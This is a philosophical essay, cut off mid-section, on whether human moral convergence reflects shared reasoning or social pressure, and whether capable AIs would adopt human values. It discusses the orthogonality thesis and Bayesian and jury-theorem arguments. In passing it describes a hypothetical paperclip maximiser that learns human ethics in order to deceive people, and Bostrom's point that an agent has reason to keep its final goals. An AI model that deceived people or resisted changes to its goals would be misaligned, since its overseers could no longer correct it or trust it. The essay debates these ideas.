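# Human Moral Convergence: Shared Reasoning or Social Pressure, and What It Implies for Artificial Minds

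## The argument from human moral agreement to artificial minds

Moral convergence is a growing similarity of moral views among people or societies that began with different ones. The usual example is slavery, which most large societies of the past permitted and some of their ablest thinkers defended, but which hardly anyone defends now. Views on the legal standing of women and on individual rights have also converged in much of the world, though unevenly and with reversals. Philosophers have long asked what such changes are evidence of. Michael Huemer argues that the historical spread of liberal values supports moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Antirealists deny that any moral claims are true in this way.

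Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also applied this history to machines. If people who started with very different moral views came to agree because they were intelligent and thought the matter over, then other intelligent agents, including machines, might reach the same views. An essay from the research organisation Forethought proposes that developers build AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. It also proposes that people then hand decisions over to these AIs, partly on the grounds that AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people. The appeal of this proposal depends on which moral views the AIs would reach through reflection.

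Whether human moral agreement is evidence that artificial minds would also agree depends on what caused it. People may have reached a common view through argument, but they may also have copied their neighbours, absorbed the view as children or obeyed laws imposed on them. A machine outside human society might escape most of those social influences. Moral realism does not settle the question. A realist can hold that moral facts exist and that a machine would ignore them, while an antirealist can hold that minds which examine their values carefully tend to end up with similar ones.

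### The orthogonality thesis

The main obstacle to this inference is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that nearly any degree of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Most of what people pursue from day to day is a means to something else. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a goal one already has. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Given that definition, his orthogonality thesis is hard to reject, because good planning can serve an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach as well as one that wants to cure a disease.

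The thesis is about which combinations could exist "in principle". Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a note that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes.

Moral realism is no refutation of a claim this modest. David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and if Hume was right the thesis gains support, but Bostrom does not need Hume. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs urged. Or suppose that there are moral facts and that anybody who fully grasped them would feel their pull. A machine could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit,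 of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Perhaps such a man is irrational. He could still be very good at getting what he wants. (Leonard Dung has since defended the thesis at more length.)

The practical version of the orthogonality thesis concerns the agents that people are likely to build. It holds that making them more intelligent will do little or nothing to improve their goals. This does not follow from the claim about possible agents, because a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being likely. The practical version needs its own evidence, and Bostrom's paper contains only a little. He observes that an alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about loyalty and reputation if it came from a social species, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these. He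 adds that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

Most people seem not to believe the practical version. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In several, British participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, who began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent through a technical or medical breakthrough. Some versions defined "intelligence" purely as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's sense and doesn't indicate what those goals are.

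Participants still expected the cleverer AI to be more moral. They expected it to have greater moral competence, meaning that it would know the norms, foresee good and bad outcomes and explain why an act was wrong, which is reasonable. But they also expected it to have more moral motivation, meaning more concern to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. The last study asked directly how far the breakthrough would change each trait, and the average answer for the AI was 1.25 standard deviations above "no change" for competence and 0.92 for motivation. People expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

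Vignettes of this sort measure what people assume, and the assumption could be correct. Myers and Everett note that among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to deliberate safety training. The public may therefore be roughly right about current systems, but for a reason that would not apply to a system whose makers skipped that training.

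### Education, cooperation and the widening circle

Some writers draw on human history to reject the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* while working on safety at OpenAI. He accepts that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips could exist, since some brilliant and well-read people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks such cases usually take effort to produce. He proposes instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which intelligence and good goals point in rather different directions without being wholly unrelated.

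His main evidence is education. Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the practical version must think knowledge is good only in people who already share their values, and must prefer everyone else to stay ignorant. He finds that impossible to believe. On the whole, education has improved people's goals as well as their means, although the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. Education widened people's sympathies, and Aaronson credits it with the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights. In the usual story, a paperclip maximiser would master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson grants that this could happen but denies that it is the natural thing to expect.

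He also treats the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of orthogonality. He says the German academics who backed Hitler were mostly second-rate, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies had Szilard, von Neumann, Turing and many more. In his view, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the more thoughtful people.

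The war is weak evidence for this purpose. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish, and a Jewish physicist needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Even if abler people did prefer the better side, they would have been choosing it by values they already had, so their goals need not have changed. The argument from education is more serious because it concerns goals that did change, but Aaronson names education as the cause of abolition without comparing it with other possible causes.

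A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, an essay that takes up Aaronson's argument, replies that knowledge helps people reach goals they already have, and that most people already have some moral ones, such as sparing those around them pain. Learning that theft hurts its victim may therefore stop a child from stealing, but it would not stop a psychopath. By this account, education would help a paperclip maximiser make more paperclips without making it more moral.

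The economist Scott Sumner has defended a view close to Aaronson's in conversation, including a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira that Shapira (2025) published as *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?*. Peter McCluskey's reply, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), summarizes Sumner's view as the claim that agents have become more ethical as they have become more intelligent, with some hope that the pattern will continue past the human level. According to McCluskey's second reply, *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), Sumner also thinks that an AI that failed to adopt its makers' values might well have better ethics than one that succeeded, since a misaligned AI built by Nazis would have felt more for Jews than an aligned one.

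McCluskey reads Sumner as following the philosopher Richard Rorty in holding that moral claims can be true in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history. This view makes it harder to extend the argument from human agreement to machines, because an agent with a different history has no obvious reason to arrive at our moral views.

In his own reply, McCluskey splits Sumner's optimism into two predictions. The first is that cooperative agents, with ethics at least as advanced as ours, will dominate the world, and he gives this a probability above 90 per cent. The second is that those agents will cooperate with humans, and he is far less sure of this. The human precedent would be the widening of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people count. But people judge that widening by their present standards, and by those standards a series of fads would look as much like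 progress as a series of discoveries. Economic growth and life expectancy, as measures of progress, do not have this problem. McCluskey concludes that uncertainty about the moral circle should bring a sensible person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe below 90 per cent, but that lowering it to 50 per cent would require analysing the goals that developers are likely to train into their systems.

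The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the idea of a widening moral circle. His book *The Expanding Circle* (1981) traces altruism from a genetically based drive to protect kin and community to a consciously chosen ethic. Concern spread from family and tribe to nation and race, and then towards all human beings. Singer argues that the only justifiable limit is one that includes every creature that can feel pleasure or pain, because drawing the line at our own species is as arbitrary as drawing it at our own race. He compares beginning to reason to stepping onto an escalator "that leads upward and out of sight", because people who start reasoning do not get to decide how far it takes them.

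Whether Singer's picture extends to machines depends on why human moral concern has widened. It might be an accident of history, which a machine would have no particular cause to repeat, or it might be where reasoning leads anyone who does enough of it, including a machine. Singer thinks reason leads there, and his interview with the Future of Life Institute covers his move from antirealism to realism and what objectivity in ethics might mean for AI. But he has not concluded that intelligent machines will be good. In *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016), written for the World Economic Forum, he retold Bostrom's fable of the sparrows who want to raise an owl as a helper and put off the question of how to tame it. Singer advised thinking ahead if we want an owl "that is wise, and not only intelligent".

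### The argument in five steps

Aaronson, Sumner and Singer each supply parts of an argument that none of them sets out in full. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings who began with different moral views have come to hold more similar ones.
2. Reasoning caused that change.
3. The reasoning in question needs nothing specifically human, such as human emotions or a human upbringing.
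4. A sufficiently capable AI would reason about its values in the same way.
5. Having reached moral conclusions, the AI would change its final goals to fit them.

The conclusion is that capable AIs will tend towards the values on which humans are converging. This can hold in part, depending on how much of the convergence came from reasoning. If reasoning caused a third of the change in human values, we might expect an AI to share some of the resulting values, but we would be unsure which.

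Philosophers who write about orthogonality have mostly disputed the steps that concern machines. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, in effect defend step 4. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general human-like intelligence, which can also examine the goal. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why they do it. Müller and Cannon argue that an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain should be able to do this too, and that anyone who disagrees needs to give an argument. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but find it doubtful for general intelligence. They add that people who argue that AI threatens human existence often switch from one kind of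 intelligence to the other.

That seems right about the capacity to review goals, but it leaves open which goals an agent will end up with. The agent has to review its goals by some standard. If its only standards are its other goals, a strange set of goals may survive the review intact.

Bostrom's arguments make step 5, the move from conclusions to goals, the hardest to defend. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) granted that a superintelligence could surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. But Bostrom also points out that an agent will achieve more of its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it an instrumental reason to keep them. An agent may still change its final goals if it already wants to become more compassionate or, when there are other agents to bargain with, so that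 they can trust it to keep a bargain.

McCluskey uses psychopaths to test Sumner's position, which implies that they cannot empathise because their thinking lacks something. He writes that experts believe psychopaths can empathise when they have a motive to, but otherwise tend not to. His source is a summary by the AI search tool Perplexity, which is weak support. If the claim is correct, even human beings can have moral competence without moral motivation.

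### Three senses of convergence

Step 1 is ambiguous because people use "convergence" for three different things. One is standing agreement. If every known society has always approved of helping one's kin, then societies agree on this but haven't converged, because none of them changed its view.

Moral convergence here means a trend over time. The historian W. E. H. Lecky described such a trend in the lines that Singer put at the front of *The Expanding Circle*. Lecky expected different ages to share "a unity of tendency" rather than a moral standard, with benevolence reaching first the family, then a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. But even a shared tendency need not bring people closer together. If support for some right rises from 20 to 40 per cent in one country and from 60 to 80 per cent in another, the gap between them remains 40 percentage points.

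The remaining sense is agreement under ideal reflection. This is what people would agree on if they had full information, made no mistakes, and examined their values against facts, arguments and consistency, revising any that failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once proposed that an AI should work out what people would want under such conditions. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* quotes his wording, in which people "knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together". The last condition requires other people, so it would not be met by an isolated reasoner, meaning an agent that forms and revises its values without peers who can persuade, reward or punish it.

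We could infer much about machines only from this hypothetical agreement, which nobody has observed. Historians and pollsters can observe existing agreement and trends. A long trend towards some value suggests that reflection leads people to it if reflection drove the trend, which brings the argument back to its second step.

### Reasoning, social pressure and other causes

A person changes her moral view through reasoning, in the sense step 2 requires, when she does so because of facts, arguments or an inconsistency among her existing views. This can happen alone or in conversation. She changes it through social pressure when she does so, or only claims to, because of how other people would react, for example by approving of her, despising her or firing her. A rough test is whether she would have changed her mind on hearing the same arguments with nobody watching.

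Moral agreement can have causes other than shared reasoning and social pressure, and these count against different steps of the argument. Shared human nature may explain why people agreed from the start, in which case there was less convergence than is claimed in step 1. People may also have reached agreement by reasoning from sympathies that only creatures like us have, which would count against step 3. Conformity counts against step 2. So does force, because a population that gave up a practice because a stronger power banned it did not reason its way to the change. Upbringing raises the same doubt about most people who hold a view today, whatever persuaded the first people to hold it.

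Cost is another possible explanation. McCluskey observes that people mostly know the ethical case against factory-farmed chicken but seem to respond mainly to the price. He has the impression that greater wealth has made people slightly kinder to animals and that greater intelligence has not. If so, some of what looks like moral insight is people being kinder because they can afford to be. He also suspects that people treat some animals well to show other humans that they are cooperative. Caring for a dog shows this better than caring for an octopus, because a dog can display gratitude and more people notice. He sees no obvious reason for a superintelligence to send such signals.

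Real cases tend to mix these causes. Suppose a pamphlet against a cruel practice convinces a few hundred readers by argument. They shame their neighbours, who elect a parliament that outlaws the practice, and two generations later children grow up finding it unthinkable without having met the argument. Reasoning started this sequence and might well start a similar one in a machine. But most of the millions who agree at the end never read the pamphlet, so their agreement is poor evidence of how persuasive it was.

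## When agreement is evidence of shared reasoning

Suppose a pollster visits the country in the pamphlet example two generations after its parliament outlawed the practice, and asks a thousand people whether the practice was wrong. All of them say yes. If each had reached that answer alone, their agreement would be remarkable. But if 990 of them learned it from the same school textbook, the pollster has in effect questioned only the textbook's author and the other ten people.

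Agreement supports the idea that people reasoned their way to a view only so far as they would have been less likely to agree otherwise. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

P(agreement, if people reasoned to the view) ÷ P(agreement, if something else produced it)

Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose a historian starts out thinking that reasoning and the other explanations are equally likely to account for a population's shared view. If reasoning had a 90 per cent chance of producing agreement, and schooling and fear of disapproval had an 85 per cent chance, the ratio is about 1.06 and the historian's confidence in reasoning should rise from 50 per cent to about 51. If the people instead lived in scattered communities with no common schooling, and so had only a 10 per cent chance of agreeing without reasoning, the ratio is 9 and the historian's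 confidence should rise to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the same level of agreement is much better evidence of reasoning when people were unlikely to agree without it.

"Something else" covers every rival cause, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. A far-fetched rival hardly changes the ratio, even if it would explain the agreement well. If careful reasoners often end up far apart, as moral philosophers sometimes do, then reasoning doesn't strongly predict agreement, which lowers the top of the fraction.

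Most work on agreement asks whether a widely held view is likely to be true, which is a different question from whether people reasoned to it. Both questions turn on independence. Two judgments are independent when neither influenced the other and no common cause other than the truth shaped both. (An antirealist can read "the truth" here as whatever view careful reflection would support.)

### The jury theorem

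The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the classic result on independent judgments in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly. The votes are independent, so learning that one member is right makes it no more likely that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

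If each voter judges independently and is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, in a group of 11 about 75 per cent, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if 100 of those 101 voters copy the first, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as the first voter alone.

People's votes can be dependent even when nobody copies anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never meet may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Any of these can push many people towards the same mistake. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) distinguishes four kinds of independence between opinions. Which kind holds depends on what causes people's opinions and how those causes are connected.

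The theorem can fail even if we look only at cases in which the common causes are the same. Among trials where the jury heard a particular witness, for instance, the jurors' remaining differences may well be independent. But if that witness lied convincingly, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and enlarging the jury makes a wrong verdict more likely. Similarly, if a society's children all learn that some people are natural slaves, asking more of its members about slavery would not bring anyone closer to the truth.

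The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Moral realists can accept this, but antirealists need a substitute for the correct answer, such as the view people would hold after full reflection, and then have to hope that there is only one such view.

### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much correlation costs. Imagine that n judges each estimate some quantity, that their errors vary equally widely, and that the average correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones). If one judge's estimate has variance v, the variance of the average of all n estimates is

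(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges would give an equally steady average:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, a hundred judges are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent judges. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of judges is equivalent to more than five independent ones.

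| Average correlation | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, proved similar results for sources whose errors depend on one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula itself to the statistician Leslie Kish and uses it to measure how far AI models agree for bad reasons. Kohli had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of a hundred human annotators. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72 per cent of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy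 would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

The formula describes the variance of an average, but it does not predict how often a majority will be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) stress this limit in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where their panel of ten AI judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. They also found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. A panel of three leading models was worth only 1.4 independent judges, but its majority was right more often than the larger panel's (93.3 per cent against 91.5).

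For moral opinion the formula is only an illustration, because ethics has no agreed answer sheet like the ones Kohli and Hossain and colleagues used to mark the models and calculate ρ. But the table shows how a thousand people who agree can count for little more than a few independent people. Even a modest correlation puts a low limit on how many independent opinions a group can count for, and the correlation is probably more than modest among people who share a language, a religion and a school system.

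### Societies that borrow from each other

The same difficulty arises when we count societies instead of people. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred peoples and treated customs that often occurred together as evidence of a general law. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent, since some peoples might have taken their customs from a common source. Societies that borrow from each other, or that descend from the same parent society, are not separate data points, and anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

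The same problem arises in the history of slavery. In 1833, the British Parliament abolished slavery across most of the empire with a single Act. A researcher who treats Jamaica, Barbados and the Cape Colony as three separate abolitions is counting one decision three times.

Correlations between societies are also very uneven, which a single average hides. By the formula above, fifty neighbouring countries whose views correlate at 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent ones, while five societies that had no contact would count as five. A few remote cases can therefore be better evidence than a long list of European ones, so researchers who compare cultures often choose societies that are far apart in place and language. This only reduces the problem, because trade, conquest and missionaries have reached most places and the records of who borrowed what are patchy.

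### Smith's argument from past agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith used the history of moral agreement to predict what rational agents would agree on. He was answering people who take moral disagreement as a sign that there are no moral facts. He said that some of the fiercest disagreements of the past have ended, partly through moral argument. His examples were slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy.

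Smith replied that moral argument has tended to bring people to agree, so we can expect that it would continue to do so if everyone were fully rational and fully informed. On his view, their desires would then converge as well as their beliefs. He thought the best explanation of this tendency is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious and can be known by reasoning alone.

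If Smith is right, his conclusion would apply to any fully rational machine, because it concerns what all fully rational creatures would want, not just humans. It would also connect moral conclusions to final goals, since an agent that didn't want what morality requires would be less than fully rational. This would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only skill at planning. But a realist who accepts Smith's argument has some reason to expect that a machine built to reason well about everything would end up with moral desires.

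In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams questioned the inference from agreement to truth. When scientists come to agree, he argued, the best explanation may be that their answer represents how things are. He allowed that people might come to agree in ethics too, but thought it would be wrong to conclude that their convergence "has been guided by how things actually are". His contrast between science and ethics therefore depends on what causes agreement in each field, not on how much agreement there is.

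Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, observes that this thesis still lacks an argument. Supporting it requires showing what else could have made moral views converge. Hassan grants, for the sake of argument, that moral views have grown steadily more alike, then lists other possible causes. He calls them arational, meaning that they do not work by giving people good reasons for the new view.

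### Hassan's arational causes

Some of these causes operate within moral argument. A gifted or good-looking speaker can win people over with a bad argument. Hassan cites an experiment in which young Chinese men were more willing to accept an unfair division of money when an attractive woman proposed it. Listeners may also give way because they are afraid to be alone in disagreeing. Hassan's example is Muzafer Sherif's 1930s experiment, in which people's estimates of how a spot of light moved converged once they heard each other's. The two sides of a moral argument have also often been unequal. When one people occupies another's land, the occupiers' schools and courts spread their outlook, while prejudice keeps the other side's testimony from being believed. The losing side may then agree without having had a fair chance to object.

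Moral views can also converge without any argument. Trade, advertising and rising incomes have led more and more people to wear the same brands of shoes, and Hassan asks why moral tastes should be immune to similar forces. People may also value agreement for its own sake, as a football team needs everyone in the same colour but has no deep reason to prefer red to blue. Open political pressure can produce agreement too. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule could escape a special tax by converting, and nobles in medieval Scandinavia saw Christianity as a route to wealth and security. The converts' descendants then grew up with the new norms and held them sincerely.

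A realist can answer that such causes explain particular episodes but not the pattern. David Brink, another philosopher, argued that when people's attitudes to practices such as slavery have undergone informed reflection, they have nearly always moved the same way, from approval to disapproval. Fear of the majority should not do that, because majorities differ from place to place. (Michael Huemer makes a similar point about the spread of liberal values, and Jeroen Hopster disputes it.)

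Hassan responds that one arational process can also produce a broad pattern. He describes Friedrich Nietzsche's story, in which oppressed people resented their rulers and came to prize equality and compassion because these protected the weak. Every hierarchical society has people who stand to gain from such values, so the values spread widely and in a consistent direction. Hassan doesn't insist on Nietzsche's version, and also mentions Shaun Nichols's proposal that norms last longer when they fit human emotions.

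J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective values, proposed a simpler process of this kind. He explained moral disagreement as a result of people's codes reflecting their ways of life. People approve of monogamy, for example, because they live monogamously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that a theory built on this idea might explain convergence as well as disagreement. Over the past two centuries, much of the world has moved from farms to cities and from family work to wage work. If moral codes follow ways of life, they should have grown more alike even if nobody had argued about them.

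Hassan goes too far in saying that the "mere possibility" of such explanations defeats the realist's appeal to the pattern. Almost any evidence has some possible alternative explanation, and an alternative lowers the likelihood ratio only to the extent that it was plausible to begin with and would have led people to agree. Nietzsche's explanation is hard to confirm and doesn't easily account for reformers who argued on behalf of others, such as free abolitionists. Converging ways of life are better documented and are a stronger objection to Smith. Hassan's more careful conclusion still holds. Anyone who argues from convergence to moral truth must examine the history and show that argument was the main cause of the convergence and that it worked through good reasons.

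Hassan limits this conclusion to ordinary people's moral views. Agreement among moral philosophers, who spend their careers studying the arguments, might be better evidence, though he is cautious about that too. Philosophers also read one another and often train in the same few departments.

### Whether science is different

Arational causes, such as admiration for good speakers and fear of losing a job, can influence scientists too. Hassan thinks that even if such causes undermine the inference from moral agreement to moral truth, they don't undermine the inference from scientific agreement to scientific truth. Following Mackie, he argues that scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about which experiment would settle it, whereas people who disagree about morals have no accepted procedure for settling their disagreements. He also finds it implausible that people would fear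 dissenting in disciplines that exist to make discoveries and challenge established ideas.

Hassan's claim about fear is doubtful. In a 1974 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman described how measurements of the electron's charge changed after Robert Millikan got a figure that was slightly too low. Later measurements rose gradually towards the right value over years, because physicists who got a figure far above Millikan's looked for a mistake, while those who got one close to his did not look so hard. In the Soviet Union, the state made Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity official, and geneticists who opposed it lost their posts and sometimes their lives.

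Scientists do not work independently either. In *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis*, Lougheed suspects that few of them reach a view on evolution or climate change without relying on their colleagues' research. If only fully independent opinions counted, both scientific and moral consensus would lose much of their weight.

The point about method holds up better, and it explains how these errors were corrected. The electron's charge did not depend on what physicists expected, and their measurements eventually converged on it. Biologists abroad kept getting results that Lysenko could not explain, and Soviet biologists abandoned his theory in the 1960s. Physicists and biologists are as open to social pressure as anyone, but a false theory's predictions sooner or later fail, so lasting worldwide agreement on it is less likely.

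Smith might object that physics is the wrong comparison, because he thinks people discover moral truths by reasoning alone, as they do mathematical ones. Mathematicians do agree without experiments, but they can check a proof line by line, and a computer can check a formal proof the same way, whoever wrote it. Nobody has a comparable way to check an argument about euthanasia. A critic can point out that the argument is inconsistent, but its defender can often restore consistency by giving up a different premise from the one the critic had in mind.

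The contrast is still less sharp than Hassan makes it, because many moral disputes are partly about facts. Defenders of slavery often said that enslaved people were incapable of education, and Frederick Douglass's books were public evidence against that claim. When people give up a moral view because a factual claim behind it turned out to be false, evidence supports their change of mind just as it would in science. The doubt applies in full to any disagreement that remains once people agree about the facts.

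### Whether dependent believers add weight

People can learn a view from someone else and still think about it, so their agreement may still be some evidence for the view. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such believers.

Alvin Goldman, who wrote an influential treatment of how non-experts should choose between experts, used the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru does. Ten thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman showed that this also holds for followers who are not so slavish. A follower who adopts 40 per cent of the guru's opinions, picked without regard to their truth, adds nothing either. For a follower's agreement to count, it must be more likely when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong:

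When a guru holds a view, a follower's agreement is further evidence for that view only if the follower is more likely to agree when the view is true than when it is false.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey goes further and rejects the idea that dependent opinions carry no weight. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), illustrates Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad takes his answer from Beth. If Chad checks the answer before writing it down, an onlooker has more reason to trust it. If he doesn't check it but considers whether Beth is good at logic, his trust is some evidence that she is. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. A student who copies blindly is non-autonomously dependent, but he is also irrational, so in her view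 he is not Beth's intellectual equal and we can discount his agreement for that reason alone.

Barnett accepts most of what Lackey says about these cases but denies that it defeats the traditional principle. He proposes that an opinion adds nothing when one could have predicted it with certainty from opinions one already knew. Blind copying makes an opinion predictable in this way, but checking usually doesn't, because Chad might have found a mistake.

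Suppose, adapting Barnett's examples, that Beth is right five times out of six on yes-or-no questions, so the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. If Chad copies her blindly, his agreement leaves the odds at 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. If he is equally good and works alone, his agreement raises them to 25 to 1, or 96 per cent. If he copies her but catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer, he always agrees when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong. His agreement then doubles the odds to 10 to 1, or 91 per cent, so it is still considerable evidence that she is right, even though he depends heavily on her.

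Moral views adopted from other people can also count as evidence, provided that those who adopted them were ready to reject a bad argument. A planter's son who read an abolitionist pamphlet, tried to refute it and failed was influenced by its author, but his agreement is still some evidence. A neighbour who signed an abolitionist petition because everyone else on the street had done so adds little or no evidence.

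Another of Barnett's cases poses more of a problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about machines from human agreement. In it, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one woman, Dawn, judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say that a certain chicken is male and Dawn says that it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions have only applied one method millions of times. This holds even if each of them discovered the method alone and they have never met.

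Human beings might be in that position about morality. If people everywhere reason from the same sympathy for suffering and the same resentment of cheats, isolated societies could reach the same conclusions by real reasoning, without social pressure, and their agreement would still reflect only one method. A machine without those feelings would be like Dawn, and the number of humans who agreed would be no reason to expect it to agree with them. So step 3 of the argument about machines remains in doubt even if the evidence rules out social pressure.

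### Five tests for reasoning and pressure

To tell reasoning from pressure we need evidence that would be likely if people had reasoned and unlikely if others had pushed them. Five findings would qualify:

1. People reached the view separately, without contact and without a common source.
2. People move towards the same view whatever the majority around them believes.
3. People keep the view after the pressure to hold it has gone.
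4. People hold the view in private as well as in public.
5. People respond to the strength of the arguments, and not just to how often they hear them or from whom.

Separate origins make agreement stronger evidence of shared reasoning because they rule out copying, which reduces the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They are also rare. Historians can usually show that two societies had some contact, and it is hard to prove they had none. Even people with no contact may share a human nature, as the chicken-sexers illustrate. If several remote societies gave up a practice they had once defended, that would be stronger evidence than if they had always condemned it, because a fixed human nature explains constant agreement more easily than change.

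Looking at local majorities avoids some of these difficulties because it works even where people are in contact. Suppose 80 per cent of residents approve of child labour in one town and 20 per cent in another. If people simply drift towards their neighbours' opinion, approval will rise towards 100 per cent in the first town and fall towards zero in the second. If good arguments against child labour are changing people's minds, approval should fall in both. Brink's observation about the direction of moral change is evidence of this sort. But people may care about a majority outside their own town. Someone who wants to trade with a rich foreign power, or to be admired by it, may adopt its views over those of the neighbours. Researchers therefore have to work out which majority mattered to people before concluding that they moved against it.

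A change of regime can act as a natural experiment on pressure. If a government stops punishing dissent from a moral doctrine and half the population drops the doctrine within a year, fear was probably sustaining it. If the doctrine survives, the reason is harder to identify. Hassan's converts had children who sincerely believed what their parents had accepted out of fear, because they were raised with it, so a norm can outlast the threat that established it by centuries. The best evidence comes from people who were adults when the pressure began and who kept the view after it ended, though even they may have got used to it.

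Anonymous surveys and secret ballots can reveal whether people privately believe what they say. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, for instance, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line much less often when they could write their answers down. A gap between private and public views is a strong sign of pressure, but the lack of one is a weaker sign of reasoning, since people also come to believe things sincerely because everyone around them does.

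Sensitivity to argument is the most direct evidence of shared reasoning. Goldman's condition, applied to arguments, is that people should be more likely to change their minds when an argument is good than when it is bad. To test this, an experimenter could have the same speaker give one audience a sound argument for a moral view and another audience an equally fluent argument with a fallacy in it. If both audiences change their views equally, the speaker's manner or the view's popularity probably explains the change.

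It is hard to grade moral arguments without first deciding which conclusion is right, because graders who already favour a conclusion tend to find the arguments for it strong. Logical validity and the truth of factual premises are safer standards, because people on both sides can check them. A researcher can also tell people who were persuaded by an argument that its main factual claim was false, and count how many change back. Those who change back were relying on the claim, while the rest may have other good reasons for the view or may have been following the speaker.

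## Moral agreement across cultures and the part played by human nature

How much moral agreement there is to explain depends on what counts as agreement. Two societies can praise the same behaviour but rank it differently when it conflicts with something else they praise. People who agree on the ranking can still disagree about the theory that justifies it. Researchers have found a great deal of agreement in what people praise, but much less in how they rank it or which theory they hold.

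### Behaviour that people praise everywhere

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They took seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. They predicted that people in every culture would consider all seven good.

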